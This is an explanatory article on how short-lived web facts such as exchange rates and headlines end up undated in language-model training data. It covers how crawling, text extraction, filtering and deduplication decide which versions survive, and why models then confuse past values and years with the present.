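# Short-lived facts in web training data and language models' confusion about the present

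## How a page's "today" ends up in a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. It answers questions largely from what it learned there. Many of those pages contained transient facts, which are statements that stay true only for minutes to months, such as a share price or the morning's top story. Transient facts often appear on aggregator pages, which software assembles from changing items such as prices, scores, rankings and headlines.

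A live aggregator page updates every few minutes, but language models learn from stored copies, which don't change and usually have no date attached. A model may then give last winter's price as the current one. It may also get the current year wrong, which is a different mistake with partly different causes.

As an invented example, a page titled "Euro to dollar today" opens with a table of exchange rates, which lists 1 euro at 1.1642 US dollars and carries the note "updated 2 minutes ago". A single sentence below the table reads, "The euro is trading at 1.1642 dollars today, its highest level this month." A sidebar headed "Latest" lists headlines, including "Finance minister denies plan to resign".

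### What the crawler stores

At 09:14 UTC on 12 January 2026, a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what the servers send back, fetches the page. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, but many public training sets start from Common Crawl, an open archive that has collected web pages since 2007. Common Crawl publishes dated releases called snapshots, which hold pages as they stood when the crawler fetched them.

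*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages. The crawler fetched them from 7 to 20 August, so the word "snapshot", which suggests a single instant, is a little misleading. A busy price table changes thousands of times in two weeks. Only 0.7 billion of the pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so about two thirds were return visits. The currency page can therefore enter the archive repeatedly, with a different price each time.

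At this stage the archive still records exactly when each page was captured. The raw files use a format called WARC, which puts a short header before every stored page. Merity (2014), in *Navigating the WARC file format*, reproduces the header for a page of basketball items on a radio station's site. The header's WARC-Date line gives the time of capture to the second, 16:47:32 UTC on 4 December 2013. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version of each page, known as WET, with the same line in a header above the text. Because the date is only in the header, anyone who copies just the page's text loses it.

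### From web page to training text

HTML is full of menus, scripts and layout code, so the builders of a training set first run an extractor, a program that tries to keep the main text and discard the rest. Extractors differ in what they discard, and sometimes they remove a date printed on the page. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced an open collection of web text for training, compares three extractions of the same *New York Times* guide to antiques markets. Common Crawl's own plain text kept the date, along with every menu entry and a copyright line for 2019. Resiliparse kept the line "May 10, 1990" and cut most of the clutter. Trafilatura cut the date line too, so its version lists a fair in Connecticut for "June 9-10 and Sept. 1-2" but contains no year.

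The choice of extraction tool also affects how much of the currency page's rate table survives. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared resiliparse and trafilatura with an older tool, jusText. JusText generally removes tables altogether. Resiliparse keeps them as spaced-out text but can merge columns, which on a rate table might run one currency's price into the next. Trafilatura rebuilds the table but can lose the contents of the cells. Models trained on mixes that included table-heavy pages scored 11.9% on questions about tables with resiliparse's text, 3.7% with trafilatura's and 1.6% with jusText's. The choice of tool also affects whether a page gets into the training data at all. When all three outputs went through the same later filters, 61% of the surviving pages survived under only one extractor.

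Filters then remove some of the text. C4, an early and much-used training set, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested that rule on its own and found that it removed around 30% of all tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On the currency page, the rule would delete the table rows, the headlines and "updated 2 minutes ago", but keep the line of prose, which is a well-formed sentence containing the word "today".

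Removing duplicates does not necessarily solve this. Penedo and colleagues built a 15-trillion-token dataset from 96 snapshots and removed near-copies only within each snapshot, so the dataset could still contain one copy of the currency page from each.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model predicts the next token in one document after another and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Post-training then uses example conversations and human feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

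Dataset builders can keep the dates. The pipeline in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) extracts timestamps from the archive files along with each page's address. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles, stores publication dates in a separate field. It gets them from trafilatura, the tool that cut the 1990 line from the running text. But a model can't learn from dates stored this way unless someone feeds them in during training.

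### "Today" without a date

The currency page has several dates that one could feed in. Its crawl date, when the crawler fetched it, is 12 January 2026. Its publication date, when someone wrote or last revised the text, is 09:12 that morning for the rate table but might be 9 January for the story about the minister. Each fact also has a validity period, the time during which it is true. The exchange rate is valid for perhaps a minute, while the headline may stay at the top of the list until lunch and the minister's title is correct until she leaves her post. The guide to antiques markets shows how much these dates can differ. The newspaper published it in 1990, and the copyright line suggests a crawl in or after 2019. Some of the fairs it lists lasted a weekend, while the market held on the "third Sunday" of the month from May through October could have kept to that pattern for decades.

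Linguists call words such as "today", "latest" and "current" indexicals. Like "here" and "I", they refer to different things depending on who uses them, when and where. A visitor to a live page can tell what "today" means because she is reading it that day, but that context is lost once the page is stored without its date. "The euro is trading at 1.1642 dollars today" was true on one morning, and nothing in the sentence shows which.

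The effect on a text predictor can be written down. Let *c* be the text so far ("The euro is trading at"), *x* the words that come next and *t* the day on which the page stood like that. An ideal predictor that learned from undated copies would give

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_t P(t \mid c)\,P(x \mid c, t)$$

The first factor is how likely the text is to come from a given day, and the second is the price on that day. With no date in *c*, the first factor depends mostly on how many copies from each day the training set contains. So the prediction is a blend of old prices, weighted towards the days with the most copies, whether or not those days are recent.

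Real models are more complicated than this, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found a comparable effect with Wikipedia. The versions of its articles that best matched a model's knowledge could be years older than the developer's stated cutoff. The paper calls the date of those versions the model's effective cutoff. It tested Wikipedia and newspaper articles but not price pages, so the blend is still an inference for those.

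### Two different errors

Suppose the finance minister did resign, in February 2026, and consider two models in use on 1 December of that year.

The first model's system prompt, a block of text that the company running the model places before the user's conversation, contains the correct date. When a user asks who the finance minister is, the model still names the woman who resigned in February.

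The second has no date in its prompt and treats 2024 as the current year. When a user asks how long ago euro banknotes came into use, the model subtracts the correct year, 2002, from 2024 and answers 22 years. The right answer is 24, and the error comes entirely from the model using the wrong current year.

Fixing one error may not fix the other. Putting the date in the first model's prompt did not supply the fact of the resignation. Retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input, might have supplied it. But retrieval can fail with the second model, because a model that assumes the year is 2024 may treat a page from December 2026 as a misprint or a fake. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 similarly disputed a user's evidence that the year was 2025.

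One error can also lead to another. If a model's assumed date is 12 January 2026, a remembered rate of 1.1642 dollars per euro looks current, which gives no reason to check it. This matters most when the model runs as an agent, in a loop where it can call tools and take actions such as sending payments. If the agent has to settle a 10,000-euro invoice in dollars and the euro has since fallen to 1.10 dollars, using the remembered rate makes it send 642 dollars too much.

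Some evidence suggests that the two errors enter a model at different points. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues asked two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the current year at successive stages of training. After pretraining alone, the answers were scattered, with averages between 2011 and 2016, although the data ran to 2023. After the first step of post-training, they settled on 2023. The researchers then repeated that step on copies of the smaller model, shifting every year in the post-training examples by a fixed amount. The models' answers shifted with those years, by as much as two centuries.

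A model's answer to "what year is it?" depends a good deal on its post-training conversations, so frozen web pages alone don't explain it. Web text does affect whether the model uses "was" or "will be" for a given year, which van Adrichem and colleagues measured separately. None of their experiments isolated pages that say "today", so we can still only guess how much those pages contribute to confusion about the date.

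### Why fresh data still goes stale

Better crawling could shrink the first error but not remove it. Developers usually publish a reported cutoff, the date they give for the end of a model's training data, and release the model some time later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on 9 June, more than four months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release on 1 September, a gap of two months. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which followed in November.

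Release is only the start of a model's working life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* supplies the cutoffs of some older models. Together they show how long people go on using knowledge that stopped growing at the cutoff:

| Model | Reported cutoff | Retirement | Months from cutoff to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
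| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 5 January 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | still active in early December 2026 | 16 so far |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | not before 9 June 2027 | at least 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | not before 1 September 2027 | at least 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | not before 9 November 2027 | at least 16 |

The months are counted from the end of the cutoff month. Temporal misalignment is the gap between the period a model's training data describes and the period when people use the model.

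If a developer fetched the whole web at once on 31 January 2026, and every statement in it were true at that moment, each fact would stay correct only for the rest of its validity period. The model in this example is released on 9 June and stays in service until at least the following June, as Claude Fable 5 will. Every exchange rate in the training set is wrong within minutes, long before training ends. The minister's name becomes wrong in February, months before the release. A tax rate fixed for the calendar year is correct at release, but if the government changes it for 2027, it is wrong from 1 January, with at least five months of service left. The year in which euro banknotes came into use stays correct throughout.

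## Finding and dating short-lived facts in a web crawl

To keep old prices and headlines from being mistaken for current ones, a dataset builder must first find them in the crawl. This requires software, because a single snapshot holds billions of pages. The builder can classify the pages by format, estimate how fast each kind changes, and then date each page or, better, each item on it. Every step involves some guesswork, and dating is hardest on aggregator pages.

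### Sorting pages by format

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, where the format is the kind of page, whatever its subject. The researchers defined each format and had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label about 80,000 pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those labels, since running the large one over a whole corpus would take too much compute. The small model labelled 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which the researchers had already filtered and deduplicated.

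These are the formats most likely to hold transient facts, with their shares of that corpus:

| Format | Typical content | Share of tokens | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | descriptions and promotions of a product or service | 11.5% | 23.0 |
| News article | journalists' reports on current events | 9.0% | 18.0 |
| Content listing | catalogues, search results, headlines with short snippets | 7.9% | 15.8 |
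| Listicle | "Top 10" articles and the like | 3.1% | 6.2 |
| Structured data | tables, datasheets, glossaries | 2.1% | 4.2 |

Product pages and content listings together come to 38.8 billion tokens, nearly a fifth of the corpus.

The actual amount of transient text could be higher or lower than that figure. Many product pages are stable. WebOrganizer counts a university's course description as a product page, and the description of a hammer may stay accurate for ten years even if the price beside it changes after a month. A news report that a minister resigned yesterday also remains accurate for a reader who knows the report's date.

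On the other hand, a stock ticker can appear in the margin of any page. WebOrganizer gives each page only its most prominent format, so it labels a blog with a ticker as a blog, and personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of tokens. The extractor can also affect the label. If it has already dropped the rate table from the currency page in the earlier example, the classifier receives little more than a sentence about the euro and might label the page as news.

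The labels also contain errors. On pages where the large model was confident, the small model gave the same label 91.8% of the time, but only 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. The shares also describe the corpus before any quality filtering, which often removes many product pages and listings.

### Labels for how long a page stays useful

Format is only a proxy for how soon a page's content goes out of date. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) labelled this directly, using a language model to rate 14 million web documents for "timeliness" on a scale from 1 to 5, with a sixth label for pages the model could not judge. Level 1 covers stock prices, weather reports and breaking news, which go out of date within hours or days. Level 2 covers content such as quarterly reports and product launches, which stays current for weeks or months.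 Level 5 covers scientific laws, historical facts and how-to guides.

In one part of a private web corpus at Amazon, 11.7% of tokens were on pages at levels 1 and 2, and 32.7% were on pages at level 5. The remaining 55.6% were on pages in between, such as general explanations with a few time-bound details, so the 11.7% doesn't include every page that contains a transient fact. The sample came from just below the top of the corpus's quality ranking, and lower-quality pages may have a different mix.

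The label also picks out news more than price lists. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the tokens at level 1. The researchers' fast classifier for labelling a whole corpus reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, so it would miss a ticker at the bottom of a long article.

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement. Nobody seems to have published a count of the individual prices, rankings or tickers captured in a training corpus. That would require marking statements within pages, including sidebars, and checking how long each stayed true. Until someone does this, any estimate of the number of such facts is inferred from page types.

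Public labels could at least extend the page-level figures to more corpora. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to rate documents on 18 properties, including time-sensitivity, on four levels, and the ratio of real content to menus and other navigation. They released labels for more than three billion documents from several well-known training sets, which anyone can tally without relabeling the documents. For a new crawl, their largest model labels 27 documents a second on one H100, a data-center chip, so the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot would take about 22,000 chip-hours.

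### How often pages change

Search engines need estimates of when to revisit a page, so researchers measured how often pages change long before language models existed. Four of the larger studies are by Cho and Garcia-Molina, Fetterly and colleagues, Adar and colleagues, and Elsas and Dumais. The figures below come from two later reviews, *Change Detection and Notification of Web Pages* (Mallawaarachchi, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2019) and *Look back, look around* (Dang, Bucur and colleagues, 2021).

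| Study | Pages | Schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) | 720,000 from 270 websites | daily for 4 months | 40% changed within a week |
| Fetterly and colleagues (2003) | 150 million | weekly for 11 weeks | about 65% did not change |
| Adar and colleagues (2009) | 55,000 that people had visited | hourly for 5 weeks | 34% did not change; the rest changed every 123 hours on average |
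| Elsas and Dumais (2010) | 2 million | weekly for 10 weeks | 62% did not change significantly |

The results differ partly because the studies sampled different pages. Adar and colleagues took their pages from the browsing of 612,000 people, who mostly visit pages that change. Fetterly and colleagues took a much broader sample, and even there the rate of text change varied by type of site. It was almost 30% for .com pages and below 10% for .edu pages.

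All four studies are at least sixteen years old, and software now assembles many more pages on request. A newer study, *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), sorted about 8,000 questions by how fast their answers change, from "timeless" to "real-time". It ran a web search for each question, downloaded the top results, and downloaded the same pages again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. It counted a page as changed if the main text differed at all from the first copy.

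These comparisons gave an estimated half-life for each class, the time after which half its pages have changed. The half-life was 3 hours for fast-changing questions, 15 hours for medium ones and 16 days for slow ones. The estimate for real-time questions was 30 seconds, but that class had only 72 questions and the earliest repeat visit came after an hour, so the figure is an extrapolation. The data can support little more than "well under an hour".

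The most useful result may be the 22-day half-life for timeless questions. The answers to those questions don't change, but the pages that contained them did. A site may have reworded a paragraph, added a comment or swapped a list of related links.

A page can therefore change without its facts changing, as when new headlines push an older one off the currency page. Olston and Pandey, whose work both reviews describe, separated passing content such as advertisements from lasting content such as blog posts. They found that how often a page changes does not predict how long its content lasts. On one of their two samples, about a third of the changing content "scrolled", with new items pushing older ones down the page.

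A page that names the finance minister can also stay unchanged for years after she resigns if nobody maintains it. Page-change rates help a builder decide which pages to suspect, but they are a poor substitute for knowing how long a particular fact stays true.

### How long a value holds

For a single value, such as a price, the simplest model assumes that a change is equally likely in every short stretch of time, however long the value has already stood. If such values last for a time *m* on average, the probability that one still holds at a time *t* after the crawler saw it is

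$$P(\text{still holds after } t) = e^{-t/m}$$

Suppose shop prices last 60 days on average, and a crawler copied 1,000 of them on 12 January 2026. A language model trained on those copies is released on 9 June, 148 days later. The formula gives $e^{-148/60} \approx 0.085$, so about 85 of the 1,000 prices are still correct at release. On 1 December, 323 days after the crawl, the formula gives about 0.005, so about 5 prices are still correct.

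The half-life is about 0.69 times *m*. The formula doesn't depend on how long a value had already been in place, so the builder needs only the crawl date and a reasonable guess at *m*, not the date when the shop set the price.

The evidence for the formula is mixed. Grimes crawled 23,200 pages every hour, 500 times. According to Dang and colleagues, few pages clearly fitted the constant-rate pattern, but only a small portion departed from it significantly. Changes were also less frequent at night and at weekends.

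The formula is least accurate for facts that are updated on a schedule. If a statistics office publishes an unemployment rate every 30 days, a figure copied on publication day will still be the latest after two weeks but not after five. With *m* set to 30 days, the formula puts the probability that the figure is still the latest at 63% after two weeks and 31% after five.

Averaging over very different pages can also produce misleading estimates. Santos and colleagues, also covered by the review, revisited nearly 50,000 pages about Ebola and films every day for a month. Almost all of the pages changed either on hardly any visits or on nearly every one. If half the values in a corpus last a day on average and the other half last ten years, the overall average is about five years. Putting that average into the formula gives an estimate that 98% of the values still hold after a month, when the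 real share is about half. This is a good reason to sort pages by format first and estimate a separate lifetime for each kind.

A builder can try to estimate *m* from Common Crawl, which revisits many of the same pages. If a price appears in eleven monthly snapshots and differs from the previous copy in eight of the ten comparisons, dividing ten months by eight gives an average lifetime of 1.25 months. This estimate is too long, because the price may have changed several times between two visits.

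The formula offers a correction. It gives the probability of a month without any change as $e^{-1/m}$, with *m* in months, and the observed share of unchanged months is 0.2. Setting the two equal gives

$$m = -\frac{1}{\ln 0.2} \approx 0.62 \text{ months}$$

which is about half the naive figure. If all ten comparisons show a change, the estimate falls to zero, and monthly copies can't distinguish a price that changes every week from one that changes every minute. For the fastest pages the builder needs more frequent visits, or has to make an assumption. Models that predict how long one particular fact will last are a separate line of work.

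### Ways of dating a page

To use the formula, the builder needs a date on which the value held. The crawl date is the easiest to get, since Common Crawl records it to the second. Nothing in the stored text can be newer than that date, but the text can be much older. *iCrawl* (Gossen, Demidova and Risse, 2015) measures this gap as the fetch time minus the estimated creation time. The creation time is the harder of the two to determine.

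For news, the gap between publication and crawl is usually small. *Infini-News* counts articles per month by crawl date and by publication date, and the two counts mostly differ by less than a million. However, its articles come from a crawl devoted to news, and errors in individual articles can cancel out in monthly totals. On the general web, the gap can reach decades, as with the 1990 guide to antiques markets.

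Some web servers send a Last-Modified header, which gives the time the page last changed. In the Common Crawl data that *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) examines, only about 600 million of 3.4 billion responses (18%) included it. The date can also be wrong. According to SalahEldeen and Nelson's *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013), many servers deliberately report a recent date so that search engines will keep coming back. The paper also reproduces the header of a blog post whose web address contains the date 11 February 2012, but the header gives 27 February 2013, more than a year later.

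Many news sites and blogs put a date in a page's address, and many pages carry one in the HTML, as a byline or in hidden fields for search engines. These dates come in many formats, and software can't always determine whether 03/04/2025 is in March or April. Gossen and colleagues don't consider such metadata reliable enough to use alone, so they combine it with clues from the page's content. A date in the address also stays the same when someone later revises the text.

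Another way to date a page is to look up when it first appeared in the Internet Archive, a public collection of old web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) does this for C4, whose text comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, some of them many months after the page went up. In a sample of a million addresses, 92% had first appeared between 2011 and 2019, and a noticeable number were 10 to 20 years old at the time of the crawl.

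Dodge and colleagues use those dates to estimate when the text was written. This is reasonable for an article that nobody edits, but if a page changes, the date applies only to its address, and the text may be years newer. The audit is therefore better evidence of the age of C4's web addresses than of the age of the facts on those pages.

Combining methods helps, but less than one might hope. SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool that combines dates from web archives, the Last-Modified header, Google, two services that recorded when people first shared a link, and pages that link to the target page. They tested it on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they knew. The tool found a date for 75.9% of them, and 32.8% had the correct day. Aggregator pages would be harder to date than most of the test pages, which were news articles, blog posts and videos with one clear publication date.

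When nothing else is available, software can infer the date from the text itself. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, which began with hand-written rules and word statistics and now mostly uses neural networks. If an article mentions a particular election and a particular storm, the software may be able to narrow down the date fairly well. Words such as "today" don't help, because their meaning depends on the date the software is trying to find.

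### When one page has many dates

All of these methods produce one date per page. Suppose that the currency page's address has existed since 2011, that the Internet Archive first copied it in August 2012, and that its server builds the page afresh for every visitor. On the copy that the crawler fetched on 12 January 2026, the rate is two minutes old and the story about the minister is from 9 January. The methods then give the following:

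| Method | Date it gives | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | 12 January 2026, 09:14 | close for the rate, three days late for the story |
| Last-Modified header | 12 January 2026, 09:14 | repeats the crawl date, because the server has just built the page |
| Date in the HTML | 9 January 2026, from the story | three days early for the rate |
| First copy in the Internet Archive | August 2012 | more than 13 years early for both |
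| Inference from the text | perhaps January 2026, from the headlines | too vague for the rate, which alone could fit many days |

The date in the HTML looks the most precise but may do the most harm. A builder who applies 9 January to the whole page gets the wrong exchange rate for that day, and the mistake is hard to spot because the date is real.

A better rule is to date each item separately. A value that the page presents as current, such as the rate, should get the crawl date, since the page was showing it then. A story with its own byline should keep the byline's date. If an item has no date of its own, the builder can record the crawl date as its latest possible date. The crawl date can be wrong for a "current" value if the site has stopped updating, so a note such as "updated 2 minutes ago" is worth keeping.

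Earlier copies of a page can help date the text on it. If a headline is in the January snapshot but not the December one, it probably went up between the two visits. Jatowt and colleagues, whose method SalahEldeen and Nelson describe, split a page into parts and searched its archived versions for the first appearance of each part. They checked a version in the middle of the page's history, discarded the half that couldn't contain the first appearance, and repeated. Searching 23,000 stored versions this way takes only about 15 checks.

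The result can be no more precise than the archive's coverage, which ranges from several copies a day to gaps of more than a year. An archived page can also mix content from different dates. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found that when an archive displays an old page, the images and other files embedded in it may come from captures several years earlier or later. A chart on an archived currency page might therefore show a different year from the text around it.

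Searching by halves also assumes that an item, once it appears, stays on the page until the copy that the builder is trying to date. Headlines that scroll away for good mostly fit that assumption, but exchange rates often don't. If the euro stood at 1.1642 dollars in November, fell in December and returned to 1.1642 in January, the search can misdate a January copy to November.

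## Choosing which copies of a changing page to keep

After dating the copies of a page, a dataset builder has to decide which ones to keep. Suppose three snapshots contain the currency page, with a euro costing 1.1642 dollars in January 2026, 1.1705 in February, and 1.1583 in March. Only the rate and perhaps the headlines differ between the copies.

Copies from repeat visits like these can make up most of a large web corpus. Penedo and colleagues removed 71.5% of the tokens in a 20-trillion-token version of FineWeb by keeping only one copy per web address.

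Builders mostly handle repeated text with deduplication, using software to find the copies and remove the extras. They do this because repetition wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise passages word for word. When copies of a page give different exchange rates, which rate is kept is often a side effect of this process.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

A search for identical texts would miss the three currency pages, since each has a different rate. Many builders therefore use MinHash, a method for estimating how much text two pages share. In FineWeb it works like this:

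1. The software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. "The euro is trading at 1.1642 dollars" gives three runs: "The euro is trading at", "euro is trading at 1.1642" and "is trading at 1.1642 dollars".
2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software keeps only the smallest number from each page.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers stand in for the page.
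4. It divides the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8. If two pages agree on all 8 numbers in at least one bucket, it treats them as duplicates.
5. It joins the matches into clusters and keeps one page from each, chosen at random. If the January and March copies both match the February copy, all three go into one cluster, even if January and March don't match each other.

The method works because two pages have the same smallest hash with probability *s*, where *s* is their similarity. Similarity here means the number of runs the pages share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear on at least one of them. Each of those distinct runs is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the pages' smallest hashes match when the run that has it is on both pages.

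With *r* numbers in a bucket, the chance that all of them agree is $s^r$. The chance that this fails in every one of *b* buckets is $(1-s^r)^b$, so the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

Take a currency page of 99 words on which only the rate changes. It has 95 runs of five words, and 5 of them contain the rate, provided the rate isn't too near the start or the end. The January and February copies share the other 90 runs. Together they have 100 different runs, so *s* is 0.9. With FineWeb's settings,

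$$1-(1-0.9^8)^{14} \approx 0.9996$$

The software will almost certainly treat the copies as duplicates and discard one of the rates.

Now suppose that the extractor kept the headlines, that they account for 100 of a longer page's 300 runs, and that all of them are new in February. The copies share 200 runs out of 400, so *s* is 0.5:

$$1-(1-0.5^8)^{14} \approx 0.053$$

About 95% of the time, both copies survive.

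Comparing more snapshots raises the chance that a copy matches another, but only up to a limit. If the headlines are new every time, two copies can match only through a bucket whose eight numbers all come from the unchanging two thirds of the page. The chance that a given copy has such a bucket is $1-(1-(2/3)^8)^{14}$, or about 43%, so even with a hundred monthly copies, more than half should survive on average.

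A bare rate table is harder still to match. In "Euro 1.1642 Pound 1.3401 Yen 0.0064", every run of five words contains at least two rates. If the software treats numbers as ordinary words and every rate changes, the two versions have zero similarity. MinHash therefore tends to merge versions of a page that has a few transient facts in a lot of fixed text, but every version of a page that is almost entirely transient facts can survive.

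Fixed text seems to have had this effect in RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset with the same lead author as FineWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists the eight largest clusters that MinHash found, each with hundreds of thousands of pages. One came from the Metropolitan Opera's online shop, whose pages had different content but the same large footer. Another came from the daily section of Box Office Mojo, which tracks film ticket sales. MinHash keeps one page per cluster, so it removed almost all of those pages.

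### What four corpora keep

The FineWeb team first tried deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, starting with the newest and working back. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result did little better than models trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived. They trained another on 171 billion tokens that the process had removed and that they had then deduplicated separately. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more advertisements, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting.

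A likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. A newest-first pass deletes the old copies of pages that appear again in later snapshots, so what remains of the old snapshot is mostly pages that never reappeared. These would include old headlines and price lists, though the experiment didn't count them.

The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. This method would keep all three copies of the currency page. If a snapshot contains the same page under two addresses, as happens when a site adds tracking codes to its links, the method keeps one copy at random.

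They also tried lighter ways of removing repeats across snapshots, and none helped. One kept a single copy per address. Another removed repeated blocks of three lines and treated every number as 0 when comparing them, so a line in which only the price had changed counted as a repeat. This method removed 80.9% of the tokens.

RefinedWeb uses a stricter rule. Its builders divided the archive into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot, and deduplicated one part at a time. They kept a list of the addresses they had already used and dropped those addresses from later parts. They did this because Common Crawl often revisits pages that haven't changed, but the rule also drops copies of pages that have changed. If the January copy of the currency page is in an earlier part than the March copy, the dataset keeps January's rate. Every part mixes all the snapshots, so chance determines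 which month's copy is kept.

RefinedWeb's pipeline also cuts any passage of more than 50 tokens that appears word for word in more than one place. MinHash leaves one copy of a repeated page, but this step deletes every copy of the passage. If two versions of the currency page remain at this point, the step could remove the unchanging explanation from both and leave the rates and headlines with little context.

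*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) leaves more of the choice to the user. Its second dataset, RedPajama-V2, covers 84 snapshots from 2014 to 2023 and labels duplicates without deleting them. The software works from the newest snapshot to the oldest and flags any page identical to one it has already processed. If a page never changes, only its newest copy goes unflagged. All three copies of the currency page go unflagged because each has a different rate. Even a change to an "updated 2 minutes ago" note prevents a flag, because the software compares the plain text before any cleaning.

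RedPajama-V2 also supplies MinHash numbers for users who want to remove near-copies, but the result depends heavily on the settings they choose. For some of their own experiments, Weber and colleagues used runs of 13 words and 9 buckets of 13 numbers. With these settings, 13 of the 87 runs on the 99-word currency page contain the rate. The similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.74, and the chance of a match falls from nearly 100% to about 17%. A builder who changes the settings could therefore unintentionally keep most of the monthly copies instead of merging them.

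Only one of the four corpora, a Japanese one, was deliberately built to keep newer near-copies. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made from 21 snapshots from 2020 to 2023. Whenever MinHash found a pair of duplicates, the team kept the more recently crawled page. Fewer than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 survived, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020.

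They compared runs of five characters, so a changed price is even harder to detect. On a page of 400 characters, the shortest their filters allow, changing three digits of the rate leaves a similarity above 0.96. The copies are then practically certain to match, and the corpus would keep only March's rate from a Japanese version of the currency page.

Here is what each policy would probably do with the three copies:

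| Policy | Only the rate changed | A third of the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, within each snapshot | all three | all three |
| FineWeb's rejected test across snapshots | March | usually all three |
| RefinedWeb | one, from any month | usually one, from any month |
| RedPajama-V2, dropping flagged pages | all three | all three |
| Japanese corpus | March | all three, if the page passes the filters |

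These rules date from 2023 and 2024, and newer corpora may follow different ones. Builders don't always publish their rules, and Penedo and colleagues describe such choices as "often treated as closely guarded trade secrets".

None of the four teams tested whether its policy gave a model more current facts. They compared models on benchmarks of common sense, reading and general knowledge, where most answers don't change from month to month. FineWeb's deduplication tests also used samples of at most 350 billion tokens, or 1.75% of the full 20 trillion. If a page had one version in each of the 96 snapshots, a model in those tests would have been trained on fewer than two of them on average, rather than all 96 as with the full dataset. The finding that separate deduplication works better is good evidence about general ability, but very weak evidence about how a model is affected by training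 on many versions of a changing fact, such as 96 different exchange rates.

### Old text in new snapshots

Keeping the most recently fetched copy doesn't guarantee recent text, because a crawler can fetch an old article today. Cheng and colleagues measured this for Wikipedia in corpora assembled between 2019 and early 2024. The exact figures are dated, but the causes they found could affect any corpus built from web crawls.

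The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They then searched several training sets for text resembling each article and examined the ten best results. If a result differed from some monthly version by no more than 20% of its characters, they counted it as a copy and assigned it to the month with the most similar version.

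One of these training sets, the first RedPajama dataset, combined C4, five Common Crawl snapshots (one from each year from 2019 to 2023), and a March 2023 dump, or full export, of Wikipedia. Despite the March 2023 dump, over 80% of the copies of Wikipedia text in the dataset matched versions from before 2023. The versions that a RedPajama model predicted best were from mid-2019, almost four years before the dump.

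The 80% may be an underestimate, because the researchers searched with the article text from the date of the dump, which should favour recent versions over old ones.

The old text came from other websites that had copied Wikipedia articles and never updated them. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 could contain versions dating back to 2016. RefinedWeb excluded wikipedia.org but still included copies from other sites.

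Deduplication should have caught many of these copies, but small differences hid some of them. C4 was supposed to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but the researchers found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. Other copies differed only in their citation numbers. RedPajama contained identical documents, even though its builders had removed repeated paragraphs. The copies from the web often had such duplicates, while the dump usually contained each article once, so the old versions outnumbered the new.

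More thorough deduplication can also make the problem worse. Pythia, a family of open models, has one set trained on the Pile, which includes a March 2020 Wikipedia dump three times, and another trained on a deduplicated version. The standard models had an effective cutoff of March 2020 for Wikipedia, matching the dump. The models trained on deduplicated data had an earlier one, because older copies from Common Crawl made up more of what remained after the extra copies were removed.

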